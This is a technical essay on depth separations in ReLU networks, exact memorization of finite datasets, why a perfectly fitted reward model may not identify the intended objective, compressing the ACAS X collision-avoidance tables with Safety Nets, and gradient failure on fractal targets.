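A depth separation is a proof that some function needs far more units with fewer layers than with more. For approximation, the proof starts from a target function f_d and a probability distribution D_d for each number of inputs d. The error of a network N is the average of (N(x) − f_d(x))² over inputs x drawn from D_d. The proof then establishes two facts:

- Some network with more layers has a small error, and its width grows only polynomially in d.
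- Every network with fewer layers has an error above some threshold, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in d.

The lower bound in a depth separation holds for all possible weights of the shallow network, though some proofs limit how large the weights may be. No training method or amount of data can get around such a bound. But whoever writes the proof chooses the target and the distribution, so a separation shows that at least one difficult pair exists, not whether a given reward resembles it.

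Depth-separation results also differ in the error they rule out. Vardi and Shamir, in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, require only that the shallower network cannot reach an error of 1/p(d) for some polynomial p. Most proofs establish the stronger result that it cannot reach some constant error.

### The sawtooth

Adding units to a layer adds pieces to a piecewise-linear function, while composing such functions can multiply their pieces. Matus Telgarsky built the best-known example in 2015 from the tent map

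T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. In each half, T(x) runs through the whole interval from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises and falls once in each half. Every further composition doubles the number of pieces. Ten compositions give 1,024 pieces, which form 512 teeth. Each composition takes one hidden layer with two units, because the weighted sum at the end of T merges into the next layer. The whole network has 20 units.

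With one input, a single hidden layer of m units bends in at most m places, so its output has at most m + 1 linear pieces. It needs at least 1,023 units to match the sawtooth exactly, and approximating the sawtooth closely also takes many units. On each tooth, a straight line has a mean squared error of at least 1/12, and each bend lies inside at most one tooth. The output of a 100-unit layer is therefore a straight line on at least 412 of the 512 teeth. For uniformly distributed inputs, its error is at least (412/512)/12, or about 0.067, compared with 0.083 for the constant ½.

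A second hidden layer closes most of this gap. Composing five copies of T gives a zigzag with 32 pieces, which one layer of 32 units can compute directly. Two such layers give 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces with 64 units, because a ReLU in the second layer bends wherever its input crosses zero, and a 32-piece zigzag can cross zero 32 times. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) applies the same effect to functions with arbitrary values at their bends. A single hidden layer needs one unit per bend, whereas two layers with widths proportional to N can handle N² bends.

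*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives Telgarsky's general theorem. For every sufficiently large L, some network with on the order of L² layers and L² units computes a function that no network with at most L layers and 2^L units can closely approximate. Vardi and Shamir point out that the theorem separates a fixed number of layers from a number that grows with the problem. It does not separate, for example, two hidden layers from three.

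The sawtooth is also steep, with a slope of 1,024 after ten compositions. If x were a distance of up to one metre, the score would swing between worst and best about every millimetre.

Steepness is not an obstacle when every input is 0 or 1, because there are no inputs in between. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) describes functions of n binary inputs that a network of constant width can compute exactly with about n layers. With any fixed number of layers, exact computation requires width that grows exponentially in n. If a tiny rounding error is acceptable, however, a polynomial-size circuit with a constant number of layers can compute the same functions using threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise.

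### One hidden layer against two

Eldan and Shamir found the first exponential separation between one and two hidden layers in approximation. Their target function depends only on the input's distance from the origin. They divide a range of distances into thin shells, whose number grows like d², and assign +1 or −1 to most shells and 0 to the rest. Two hidden layers with width of order d^(19/4) can approximate a steep but continuous version of this function. The first layer approximates the square of each input coordinate, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer approximates the target as a function of that sum.

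Decomposing functions into waves, each with a direction and a frequency, shows why one hidden layer needs so many units. A unit σ(w·x + b) changes only in the direction of w, so its frequencies, plotted as points in d dimensions, lie on a line through the origin. Weighting the function by the input distribution thickens this line into a tube of bounded radius. A layer of m units therefore covers m tubes, which far from the origin fill only about m·e^(−d) of the space. The target is radially symmetric, so its frequencies are spread evenly over all directions, and its alternating shells put a fixed share of them far from the origin. The layer needs exponentially many units in d to cover that share.

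For some unspecified positive constant c, every network with one hidden layer of width at most c·e^(cd) has an error of at least c. The bound holds however large the weights are and for almost any activation function, even if each unit uses a different one.

The target becomes steeper as d grows, so it is hard to tell whether the number of inputs or the steepness causes the difficulty. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, removed this ambiguity with a separation in which the Lipschitz constant, the size of the region and the error threshold all stay constant as d grows.

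The core of their target takes two lists of d bits, counts the positions where both lists have a 1, and returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. Shrinking the lists to fit into a ball of radius 1 would bring inputs with different answers close together, which would make the target steep. Safran and colleagues therefore add 2d coordinates that the target ignores, which place the 2^(2d) clusters of inputs a constant distance apart. A network with two hidden layers, each at most 2d wide, computes the target exactly on these inputs. The first layer checks each position for two 1s, and the second computes a zigzag function of the count.

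A network with one hidden layer and weights of size at most C has an error above 1/400 unless its width is at least exp(Ω(d))/poly(C), or exponential in d divided by a polynomial in C. A narrower network with a smaller error would give the right answer for most inputs. We could then take any input, make many randomly changed versions that preserve whether the count is even or odd, run the network on each, and average the results. This would produce a network with one hidden layer that is right about every input. That network could be converted into a circuit of threshold gates, but such a circuit was already known to need exponential width. Safran and colleagues note that their method can raise the 1/400 bound to nearly 1/16, compared with the error of 1/4 from always answering ½.

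A safety rule of this kind would accept a plan when both sensors had failed in an even number of pairs and reject it when that number was odd. The theorem also requires the inputs to cluster around exponentially many separate points. It shows that a function can have a gentle slope and still be hard for a network with one hidden layer to approximate, but few objectives that people write down have this structure.

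### A separation for every additional layer

For a decade, nobody could separate two fixed numbers of layers exponentially once the shallower network had at least two hidden layers. In August 2026, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, did so for every pair of adjacent numbers. For all d ≥ 2 and k ≥ 2, there are a target with values between 0 and 1, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and a distribution of inputs such that:

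- a network with k hidden layers of width at most C·d⁴ computes the target exactly, where C is a fixed constant;
- every network with k − 1 hidden layers of width at most 2^d / (2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24.

The weights of the shallower network may be arbitrarily large. For 40 inputs and k = 3, the theorem compares two hidden layers with three, and the bound for two is 2^40/160, about 6.9 billion units per layer. Safran does not give a value for C, but following the proof gives a width of about 11·d³(d + 1), which is 29 million units for 40 inputs. Always answering ½ gives an error of 1/12 on this target, so two layers of 6.9 billion units each can at best halve that error. Two layers of a million units each reduce it by less than 0.01 per cent.

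For up to 30 inputs, the exponential lower bound on width for two hidden layers is still smaller than the polynomial width the proof uses for three, so the theorem does not show that the third layer saves any width.

The proof extends the sawtooth idea to d dimensions. It starts with the tent 1 − |x₁| on the cube where every input lies between −1 and 1. No weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant approximates the tent with error below 1/12. One hidden layer then acts as a folding map that stretches each of 2^d tiny cubes, one near each corner of a larger cube, onto the whole original cube. Applying the tent after this map gives 2^d small copies of the tent, and each further folding layer makes copies of those copies.

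Now suppose that a shallower network has w units in its first layer. Each unit bends along one hyperplane. If the tiny cubes sat exactly at the corners, a single hyperplane could cut through half of them, so Safran shifts them slightly until no hyperplane meets more than d. The first layer then bends inside at most wd of the 2^d cubes. On each of the others it is linear and merges with the next layer, which leaves a network with one layer fewer facing the previous target. Repeating the argument until no hidden layers remain gives

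error ≥ (1/12) · (1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

At the width stated in the theorem, the last factor is at least ½, and the error is at least 1/24.

Shifting the corners only works if the cubes are very small. In the proof, their sides are shorter than 2^(−d³), or 2^(−64,000) for 40 inputs. Double-precision numbers near ½ are about 2^(−53) apart, so they cannot distinguish the points within one cube. A final rescaling reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1 but also moves all the inputs exponentially far from the origin.

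### Exactness without the extreme scale

Safran also separates two hidden layers from three on an ordinary cube, this time for exact computation. The starting point is a function that could serve as a reward:

t(x) = σ(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|).

The function t scores an outcome 1 when none of its d features deviates from its desired value, and 0 once the deviations add up to 1 or more. A network with two hidden layers can compute t with 2d units in the first layer and 1 in the second. At certain points where the deviations add up to exactly 1, t has the same kind of local structure as max(0, x, y), which one hidden layer cannot match near a tie. In a network with two hidden layers, some first-layer unit must bend at each of these points, because otherwise the first layer would be linear nearby and the second would have to produce the structure alone, which a single layer cannot do.

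Safran distorts the inputs slightly so that, among 2^(d−1) of these points, no hyperplane contains more than d. Any network with two hidden layers that equals the distorted function on the cube [−1, 1]^d then needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer, or about 13.7 billion for d = 40 inputs. Three hidden layers with widths of at most C·d⁴, 2d and 1 are enough. The target's Lipschitz constant is at most 2√d, so the result does not rely on an exponentially steep function.

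The distorted function is no longer hard to approximate once a small error is acceptable. The distortion moves each input by at most 1/(32d(d − 1)), so the original function t differs from the distorted one by at most 1/(32(d − 1)) at every point. With 40 inputs, a network with hidden layers of 80 units and 1 unit comes within about 0.0008 everywhere, so a designer who can accept that error has no reason to build the three-layer version.

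Brunck and colleagues' October theorem shows that two hidden layers can represent every piecewise-linear function, which was still an open question when *Every Layer Counts* appeared. Combined with Safran's lower bound, the theorem means that some functions can be represented with two hidden layers only at exponential width, but with three at polynomial width. So no refinement of the October constructions can make two-layer networks small for all piecewise-linear functions. Safran's bound is for a function other than the maximum, however, so it does not settle how wide the second layer must be for the worst-margin objective.

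### Common scale and ordinary objectives

Multiplying a target by a small constant reduces both its slope and the errors, while stretching the region reduces the slope but leaves the errors unchanged. To compare separations fairly, we have to rescale them to the same slope and region. The table does this for targets with a fixed Lipschitz constant and inputs that lie in, or mostly in, a ball of radius 1. It includes a 2017 result by Amit Daniely, who used waves on spheres to separate one hidden layer from two. The thresholds ignore constant factors.

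| Separation | Hidden layers compared | Limit on the shallower network's weights | Squared error ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | 1 and 2 | none | d^(−5) |
| Daniely | 1 and 2 | exponential in d | d^(−3) |
| Safran and colleagues | 1 and 2 | exponential in d | constant |
| Safran | k − 1 and k, for any fixed k | none | 2 to the power of a negative multiple of d³ |

With 20 inputs, d^(−5) is about 0.0000003. Eldan and Shamir's theorem doesn't apply to a reward model with a larger error than that, at least if the unknown constant is near 1. The threshold for Safran's hierarchy is far too small for a computer to measure.

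Safran measures the scale by the ratio RL/I, where R is the radius of the region, L is the target's Lipschitz constant, and I is the difference between the target's highest and lowest values. Rescaling inputs or outputs does not change this ratio. It grows like 2^k for a sawtooth of k compositions, and exponentially in d³ for the hierarchy. For the minimum of ten margins, each between −1 and 1, R is √10, L is 1 and I is 2, so the ratio is about 1.6. The parity example shows that a target with a small ratio can still be hard for one hidden layer, but no known separation in approximation applies to two hidden layers when the ratio is small.

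The width needed also depends on the input distribution. Hsu, Sanford, Servedio and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed in 2021 that if the inputs are uniform on a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any target with a fixed Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy. According to the summary by Safran and colleagues, randomly initialised ReLUs are enough for this with high probability. Exponential lower bounds for such targets therefore need distributions far from uniform, such as the clustered one Safran and colleagues use.

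This is reassuring only on average, and "fixed accuracy" can be a weak guarantee. Suppose that the true score is the smallest of ten margins, which vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1/11 and its variance is about 0.007. A reward model that scores every outcome 1/11 therefore has a mean squared error equal to that variance, even though it gives good and bad outcomes the same score. An error tolerance is informative only relative to how much the true score varies.

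For some familiar objectives, extra layers bring little benefit under reasonable distributions. Vardi and Shamir consider targets that add up separate functions of each input, such as penalties for effort, distance and time. If the inputs are independent and a polynomial-width network of some fixed depth can approximate such a target, so can a polynomial-width network with one hidden layer. If the target and the distribution depend only on the distance from the origin, two hidden layers are enough under mild conditions. The worst margin is neither a sum of separate functions of each input nor a function of distance from the origin alone.

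### Why well-behaved separations are hard to prove

Ordinary objectives may still need many layers, despite the extreme scale of Safran's hierarchy. Vardi and Shamir show that proving they do would often solve famous problems about circuits of threshold gates, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

The proof starts with a target whose values are polynomially bounded. Nearly all inputs must lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, without concentrating in extremely small regions. The proof then takes a deep network that approximates the target, rounds its inputs to a grid, writes the rounded numbers in binary and simulates the network's arithmetic with gates. This gives a new network whose middle layers form a threshold circuit. If a circuit with fewer layers could compute the same function, substituting it would make the whole network shallower. A target that needs many layers therefore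 gives a problem that threshold circuits also need many layers to solve.

What a separation would imply depends on the size of the shallower network:

- If it has three hidden layers, the separation would show that circuits with one hidden layer of gates are weaker than deeper ones even when their weights are arbitrarily large. Computer scientists have proved this only for weights of limited size.
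- If it has four, the separation would do the same for circuits with two hidden layers of gates, another problem that has been open for decades.
- If it has five or more, the proof would run into the natural-proofs barrier of Razborov and Rudich. They showed that most known methods for proving circuits too weak must fail against circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Circuits with three hidden layers of gates appear to have this ability.

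Safran's hierarchy avoids these consequences because its inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. The barrier also does not cover two versus three hidden layers, which Safran considers the most promising place to look for a separation at a reasonable scale. For the two-layer networks common in continuous control, we thus know of no well-behaved objective that provably needs a third layer for a good approximation, though we also cannot rule such objectives out.

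### Approximating the worst margin

For the worst-margin objective, much more precise results are available. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023), in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, give an explicit network with two hidden layers. With a large number α, let

Pᵢ = sum over j ≠ i of σ(αxⱼ − αxᵢ),

which penalises input i for every input that exceeds it. The network is

N(x) = sum over i of [ σ(σ(xᵢ) − Pᵢ) − σ(σ(−xᵢ) − Pᵢ) ].

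If xᵢ is the largest input, its penalty is 0 and its bracket equals σ(xᵢ) − σ(−xᵢ) = xᵢ. For any other input, a large enough α makes the penalty exceed |xᵢ|, so both outer ReLUs output 0. For example, with inputs 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and α = 100, the penalty for 0.3 is 100 · 0.2 = 20 and the penalty for −0.2 is larger, so only the bracket for 0.5 is nonzero.

The first layer needs d(d − 1) units for the comparisons and 2d to carry the inputs, for a total of d(d + 1). The second layer has 2d units. For ten margins, the widths are 110 and 20, while the exact Caterpillar Net has more than a trillion units in its second layer. Raising α makes the mean squared error arbitrarily small without adding units, provided that the inputs have a finite mean square and the probability that two margins differ by less than a given gap approaches zero as the gap shrinks. Independent margins with continuous distributions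 usually meet the condition on near-ties. Margins that count whole objects do not, because they have a positive probability of tying exactly.

Greater accuracy requires larger weights. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (Dutta, Safran and Valiant, 2026) extends the construction to the input of any rank, which would cover a score based on the second-worst margin or on the median of several ratings. For d inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees an error of ε with weights of up to 12d⁴/ε. With ten inputs and an error of 0.0001, that limit is 1.2 billion.

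A width of order d² is also necessary. Safran and colleagues prove that two hidden layers of width at most d²/5, with weights that grow at most exponentially in d, cannot approximate the maximum with an error below some fixed power of 1/d. With four hidden layers, a width of order d^(4/3) is enough, and if the number of layers grows like log log d, a width proportional to d is enough. Dutta and colleagues achieve that width with 45 hidden layers, whatever the value of d, with an error that shrinks exponentially in a power of d.

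A network with one hidden layer needs more width to be more accurate. If inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and weights are again at most exponential in d, such a network with width d^ℓ has an error of at least order d^(−cℓ), for some constant c and any ℓ ≥ 1. The proof uses the same tubes of frequencies as Eldan and Shamir's. It is still unknown whether the necessary width grows polynomially or exponentially in d.

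The two-layer construction's weakness as a reward model is that its errors occur around ties. When two inputs tie for the largest, the network penalizes neither and adds them together. Increasing α narrows the region where this happens but does not reduce the error at the tie itself. The corresponding network for the minimum, −N(−x), gives an outcome with margins (0.5, 0.5) a score of 1 instead of 0.5, while it correctly gives (0.9, 0.7) a score of 0.7.

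Optimised outcomes are often near a tie, although random ones rarely are. When a robot can trade distance from people for battery charge, it improves its smaller margin by giving up some of the larger one until the two are equal. An optimiser using this network would therefore move towards the outcomes that the network overrates, and would choose (0.5, 0.5) over (0.9, 0.7).

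## Fitting a finite set of examples exactly

Designers can compare a reward model with their intended objective only on a finite set of labelled outcomes. Matching the objective on a finite set is much easier than matching it everywhere. A network with one hidden layer cannot compute the smallest of three margins for every outcome, but it can score any finite set of outcomes correctly if the layer is wide enough.

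### One unit for each example

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that for any n different inputs with d coordinates each, and any real-valued labels y₁, …, yₙ, some network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights matches every label. The network has the form

f(x) = w₁σ(a·x − b₁) + … + wₙσ(a·x − bₙ).

All n units share the direction a, which has d weights. The thresholds b₁, …, bₙ and the output weights w₁, …, wₙ are the other 2n.

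The construction starts by choosing a so that the projections sᵢ = a·xᵢ are all different. Almost any direction works, because each pair of inputs rules out only the directions perpendicular to the line between them. We then number the examples in order of their projections and choose thresholds with

b₁ < s₁ ≤ b₂ < s₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ < sₙ.

Unit j is now off for every example before the j-th and on from the j-th onwards. The equation for the first example therefore contains only w₁, the equation for the second only w₁ and w₂, and so on. We can solve this triangular system from the top down because wᵢ, the only new weight in equation i, has the positive coefficient sᵢ − bᵢ.

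Suppose four outcomes each have two margins and are labelled with the worse one. The direction a = (1, 1) projects each outcome to the sum of its margins, and the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the condition.

| Outcome | Sum of margins s | Threshold b | Label (worst margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The equations are

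w₁ = −1,

2w₁ + w₂ = 1,

3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 0,

4w₁ + 3w₂ + 2w₃ + w₄ = 2.

Their solution is w = (−1, 3, −3, 3), so the network is

f(x) = −σ(s) + 3σ(s − 1) − 3σ(s − 2) + 3σ(s − 3), with s = x₁ + x₂.

It has 2·4 + 2 = 10 weights and matches all four labels.

Such networks can be very steep. If two outcomes have projections 0.001 apart and labels 1 apart, the output must change by at least 1,000 per unit of s somewhere between them. One unit per example is more than necessary. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, observe that about 4n/d ReLUs can match any real labels if the inputs are in general position, meaning no d + 1 of them share a hyperplane. They also show that the weights in this construction are far larger than they need to be.

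### What extra layers save

Adding layers quickly reduces the number of units needed for an exact fit. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) show in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that a network with two hidden layers and on the order of √n units can match the labels of most datasets with n examples.

The number of weights is harder to reduce than the number of units. In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) explain that a network needs at least n adjustable parameters to fit every possible list of n real labels, whatever its depth. This is because the possible lists fill an n-dimensional region, and a network with P parameters can produce at most a P-dimensional set of them. They also use a construction in which two hidden layers of width 6m + 2 match any real labels on up to 6m² examples. For a million examples,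 m = 409 is enough, which gives 2,456 units per layer. Compared with the network of Zhang and colleagues, this network has 4,912 units instead of a million, but more than six million weights instead of about two million.

Depth can save weights when the labels come from a finite set. For this case, Yang and Yang construct networks that match any dataset of n examples and whose size satisfies

W² L² log W ≤ c · n · (log(1/δ) + log C).

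Here W is the width and L is the number of hidden layers. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and δ is the smallest distance allowed between any two of them. C is the number of different labels, and c is a constant that depends only on the number of input coordinates.

If 1/δ, C and W all grow like powers of n, the logarithms cancel and W²L² of order n is enough. A network with several layers has on the order of W²L weights, which is then about n/L, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the number of weights. With real-valued labels, doubling the layers would leave the number of weights about the same. A reward model that only has to rank n responses falls under the case with finitely many labels, because each response's rank can serve as its label, which gives C = n.

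Yang and Yang prove that for C = n, no network with W²L² of smaller order than n can fit every such dataset exactly. With two hidden layers, the width must therefore still be at least of order √n. Their construction has at least 13 hidden layers, so a shallow network cannot achieve its saving in weights.

The method builds on *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021), which packs many labels into one weight. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, sorts them, divides them into blocks, and writes the labels in each block one after another as a single binary number. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 become binary 1011, which is 11 in decimal. A second number stores the positions of the inputs in the same way. Given an input, the network first finds the two numbers for its block. Later layers read off their digits with the tent map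 behind Telgarsky's sawtooth, compare each stored position with the input's position, and output the label for the match. A network of width 12 can fit n examples this way with √n layers and √n weights, up to logarithmic factors.

Each of those weights has to hold a great deal of information. According to *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), which restates the theorem with its bit count, the weights need up to

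log d + √(n / log n) · max(log R, log C)

bits, apart from a constant factor, where R is proportional to n²√d/δ. For a million examples with ten coordinates, two labels and a separation of 0.1, this is on the order of ten thousand bits per weight, and ordinary software uses 32. Vardi and colleagues prove that long weights are unavoidable: a network with n^(1−ε) weights, for ε up to ½, needs weights of about n^ε bits.

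The same limit follows from counting. A network stored in B bits has at most 2^B settings, and n examples with C possible labels each can be labelled in Cⁿ ways. A network that can fit every labelling therefore needs at least n·log₂C bits. Depth changes how the bits are spread over the weights but cannot lower this minimum.

When inputs can be very similar, depth does not even reduce the number of weights needed. If the separation δ may be as small as e^(−n), Yang and Yang's bounds imply that the number of weights, roughly W²L, must be of order n at any depth, even with only two labels.

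### Why a perfect fit does not identify the objective

The four-point network f scores an outcome only by the sum of its margins. For the outcome (5, −1), the sum is 4, so f outputs 2. The three-unit network g, which equals min(x₁, x₂) everywhere, outputs the worst margin, −1. Both networks fit into a layer of four units. They give the same scores to the four training outcomes, so under the Bradley–Terry model they predict the same probabilities for all six comparisons between those outcomes. Any training loss computed from these comparisons is therefore the same for f and g.

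The functions f and g disagree on an added comparison between (1, 1) and (5, −1). Under g the scores are 1 and −1, and the model predicts a 0.88 probability that a person prefers (1, 1). Under f the scores are 1 and 2, and the predicted probability is 0.27. A policy that chooses by f picks (5, −1), which violates a requirement.

More data would show that this particular f is wrong, but the same problem occurs with any larger dataset. Take n training outcomes, a new outcome z and any number v. Applying the triangular construction to all n + 1 points gives a network that matches every training label and outputs v at z. So if the hidden layer has at least n + 1 units, matching the training labels does not restrict the score the network can give to any outcome outside the training set.

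A smaller model class can remove the ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, as in the analysis by Li and colleagues, then exact score differences for d comparisons determine the weights, provided that the feature differences are linearly independent. But the weights describe the true reward only if it is also a weighted sum of those features. This is the realizability assumption, and the d examples can't establish it.

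A perfect fit also does not show that the labels contained anything to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with every label replaced by a random one. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units reached 99.34 per cent training accuracy on the random labels and 100 per cent on the true ones. On new photographs, its accuracy was 10.61 per cent after training on random labels, about the same as guessing, and 50.51 per cent after training on true labels.

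A reward model can fit random comparisons in the same way if each response occurs in only one of them. When responses recur, the comparisons may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can satisfy all three preferences, so no reward model of any size can fit them all. Failure to fit such data is therefore not evidence that the network lacks capacity.

When several models fit the training examples exactly, the one with the smallest weights may not generalise best. Zhang and colleagues tested kernel models, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, on a standard set of handwritten digits. The models fitted all training labels exactly. Preprocessing the images halved the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, but the norm of the weights in the smallest exact solution rose from about 220 to 390.

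Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out, two reward functions can induce exactly the same preferences over trajectories. This is harmless if both rewards lead to the same behaviour, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that they may not when the length of a task varies.

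Suppose the delivery robot receives −1 for every step until it delivers its parcel, so its best policy is to deliver quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns −1 into +1, and the best policy is now never to deliver. If people compare clips of 50 steps and judge each by its total reward, the change adds 100 to both totals and leaves every preference probability unchanged. An added constant is harmless when people compare single responses, but here it reverses the objective because the policy controls how many times it collects the constant.

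### When the examples are the whole domain

These ambiguities about new inputs disappear if the domain is finite and the training set contains every point in it. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to this case. The planned system ACAS X uses a large table, computed by dynamic programming, to score each possible advisory to the pilot for each combination of positions and speeds, and issues the advisory with the highest score. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, more than current avionics hardware offers, so engineers have tried to replace the table with small neural networks.

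Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied two simplified open-source versions, a horizontal system that advises turns and a vertical system that advises climbs and descents. The horizontal system has 40 subsystems, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each subsystem covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 points. The vertical system has nine subsystems with 4,053,465 points each. The aim was to reproduce a known table, so they held out no points and trained and tested each network on its entire subsystem.

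They compared networks with 2, 3, 5 and 7 hidden layers and 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 units per layer. They also varied the activation function and trained each configuration five times, for up to 10,000 passes through the data. Networks with 3 to 5 hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best, and ReLUs left fewer errors than the other two activation functions. The policy was easier to fit than the scores it came from. Training the network to pick the best advisory, instead of reproducing the scores of all advisories, reduced the median share of errors by at least a factor of ten, particularly in small networks.

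No choice of layers and units removed all the errors. A Safety Net handles them with a lookup table that stores the correct advisory for every point the network gets wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if the point is not there. The final systems had the following sizes, with parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
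| Subsystems | 40 | 9 |
| Points per subsystem | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Hidden layers of 100 units | 3 | 5 |
| Parameters per network | 21,105 | 41,809 |
| Average share of points correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for all lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The horizontal networks were wrong at about 7,500 of 2.15 million points, and the vertical ones at about 810,000 of 36.5 million. In the vertical system, the corrections take up more than 99 per cent of the memory.

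### Where the remaining errors come from

Errors on the training points could mean that the networks were too small or that training missed a better solution. Comparing the number of bits in the table and the network helps to distinguish these explanations. With nine possible advisories, a vertical subsystem's table could contain up to 12.8 million bits, whereas 41,809 parameters of 32 bits hold 1.3 million, so a network of this size cannot fit every possible table. It gets 97.77 per cent of the points right because the real table is very regular, but it may be unable to fit the remaining 2.23 per cent with any weights. For a horizontal subsystem, the table contains at most 125,000 bits and the network holds 675,000, so the comparison does not show whether some setting of the weights would fit every point.

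A network with one hidden layer of 53,792 units could reproduce a horizontal subsystem exactly, using the construction of Zhang and colleagues. But it would have more weights than the table has entries, so it would not compress the table.

The errors of the deepest networks are more clearly due to training. Christensen and colleagues found that errors increased beyond five hidden layers. Yet a seven-layer ReLU network can compute everything that a five-layer network of the same width can, because a ReLU layer's outputs are never negative and further ReLU layers can pass them on unchanged. The extra layers therefore removed no solutions, and training must have failed to find any as good as those it found with five layers. Christensen and colleagues also suspect that deeper networks were harder to optimise. They attribute the errors of the shallowest networks to a lack of depth, but they do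 not test whether those networks had better solutions that training missed.

Christensen and colleagues give two reasons why the median error rate in the sweep was ten to a hundred times higher for the horizontal system than for the vertical one. First, a vertical subsystem has about 75 times as many points, so each pass through the data provides more information. Second, the horizontal system encodes bearings of −180° and 180° as opposite ends of the network's input range, although they are the same direction. They suggest that this creates discontinuities that standard networks represent poorly, and propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which they have not yet tried.

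The explanation is plausible as an account of training, but less so as a limit on what the networks can represent. Cutting a circle open at 180° creates no jump inside the interval from −180° to 180°. The network has to learn matching advisories at the two ends separately, which is possible but takes extra units. The order also reverses in the final systems, where the vertical system, which has no angles, has a higher share of errors. Christensen and colleagues kept the best of five training runs for each subsystem, which they note raised the horizontal result above the medians, but this does not explain the reversal. A few badly fitted vertical subsystems could pull down the average without affecting the median much. Capacity may matter too, since a vertical network has to fit 97 points per parameter and a horizontal one only 2.5.

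### Between the grid points

A Safety Net uses its lookup table to give the original table's advisory at every grid point. This works for any network, because a worse network only needs a larger lookup table. But real aircraft are seldom exactly on a grid point. The horizontal grid has bearings 9° apart and distances 25 feet apart at close range but 8,000 feet apart at the far end. The Safety Net rounds each actual situation to the nearest grid point and gives the advisory stored there.

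The original table-based systems instead interpolate the scores between grid points and then choose the best advisory, so the two methods can disagree between grid points even though they agree at every one. An earlier Safety Net study by Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes and used formal verification to check agreement throughout each box. Its guarantee covers the space between grid points, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

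Refining the grid would shrink the gaps but enlarge the table. The simplified horizontal system keeps its table small by fixing the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid with similar spacing over the full range of ACAS X's horizontal version would have about 1.2 billion points per subsystem instead of 53,792.

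## Whether training finds the network that exists

A network that represents an objective is useful only if training can find its weights. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights θ₀ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁),

where η is the step size. Descent can miss good weights, as it did in the collision-avoidance networks with seven hidden layers. For some objectives the problem is worse. A deep network can represent them exactly, but the gradient at the start of training is so close to zero that descent has nothing to follow.

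### Fractals and the missing gradient

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) builds classification problems of this kind from fractals. In the simplest one, the input is a number between 0 and 1. The construction starts with the whole interval and, in each of n rounds, removes the middle third of every remaining piece. Inputs in the 2ⁿ pieces left at the end are positive, and inputs in the gaps are negative. A network with 2n hidden layers of width 10 classifies all of them correctly if the positive inputs keep a small distance from the edges of their pieces. Each pair of layers folds the remaining pieces onto one another, which leaves the same problem with one fewer round. A network with a single hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially in n.

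How well a shallower network can do depends on where the negative examples lie. If a share pⱼ of them comes from the gaps of round j, a network that recognises only the first j rounds of gaps is right on a share

P(j) = ½ + ½(p₁ + … + pⱼ)

of all examples. With five rounds and equal shares, recognising the two largest kinds of gap already gives 70 per cent. If every negative example comes from the last round, P(j) stays at one half until j = n, and a shallow network of moderate width does little better than guessing.

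In that second case, the deep network has no gradient to follow either:

- After n′ rounds, the surviving pieces have a total length of only (2/3)^n′. For large n′, it is unlikely that any unit of a randomly initialised network bends inside one of them.
- Without a bend, the network's output is linear on each piece, and so is its derivative with respect to every weight.
- Each piece holds equal shares of positive and negative examples, and both are symmetric about its midpoint. A linear function therefore has the same average over both classes, and their contributions to the gradient cancel.

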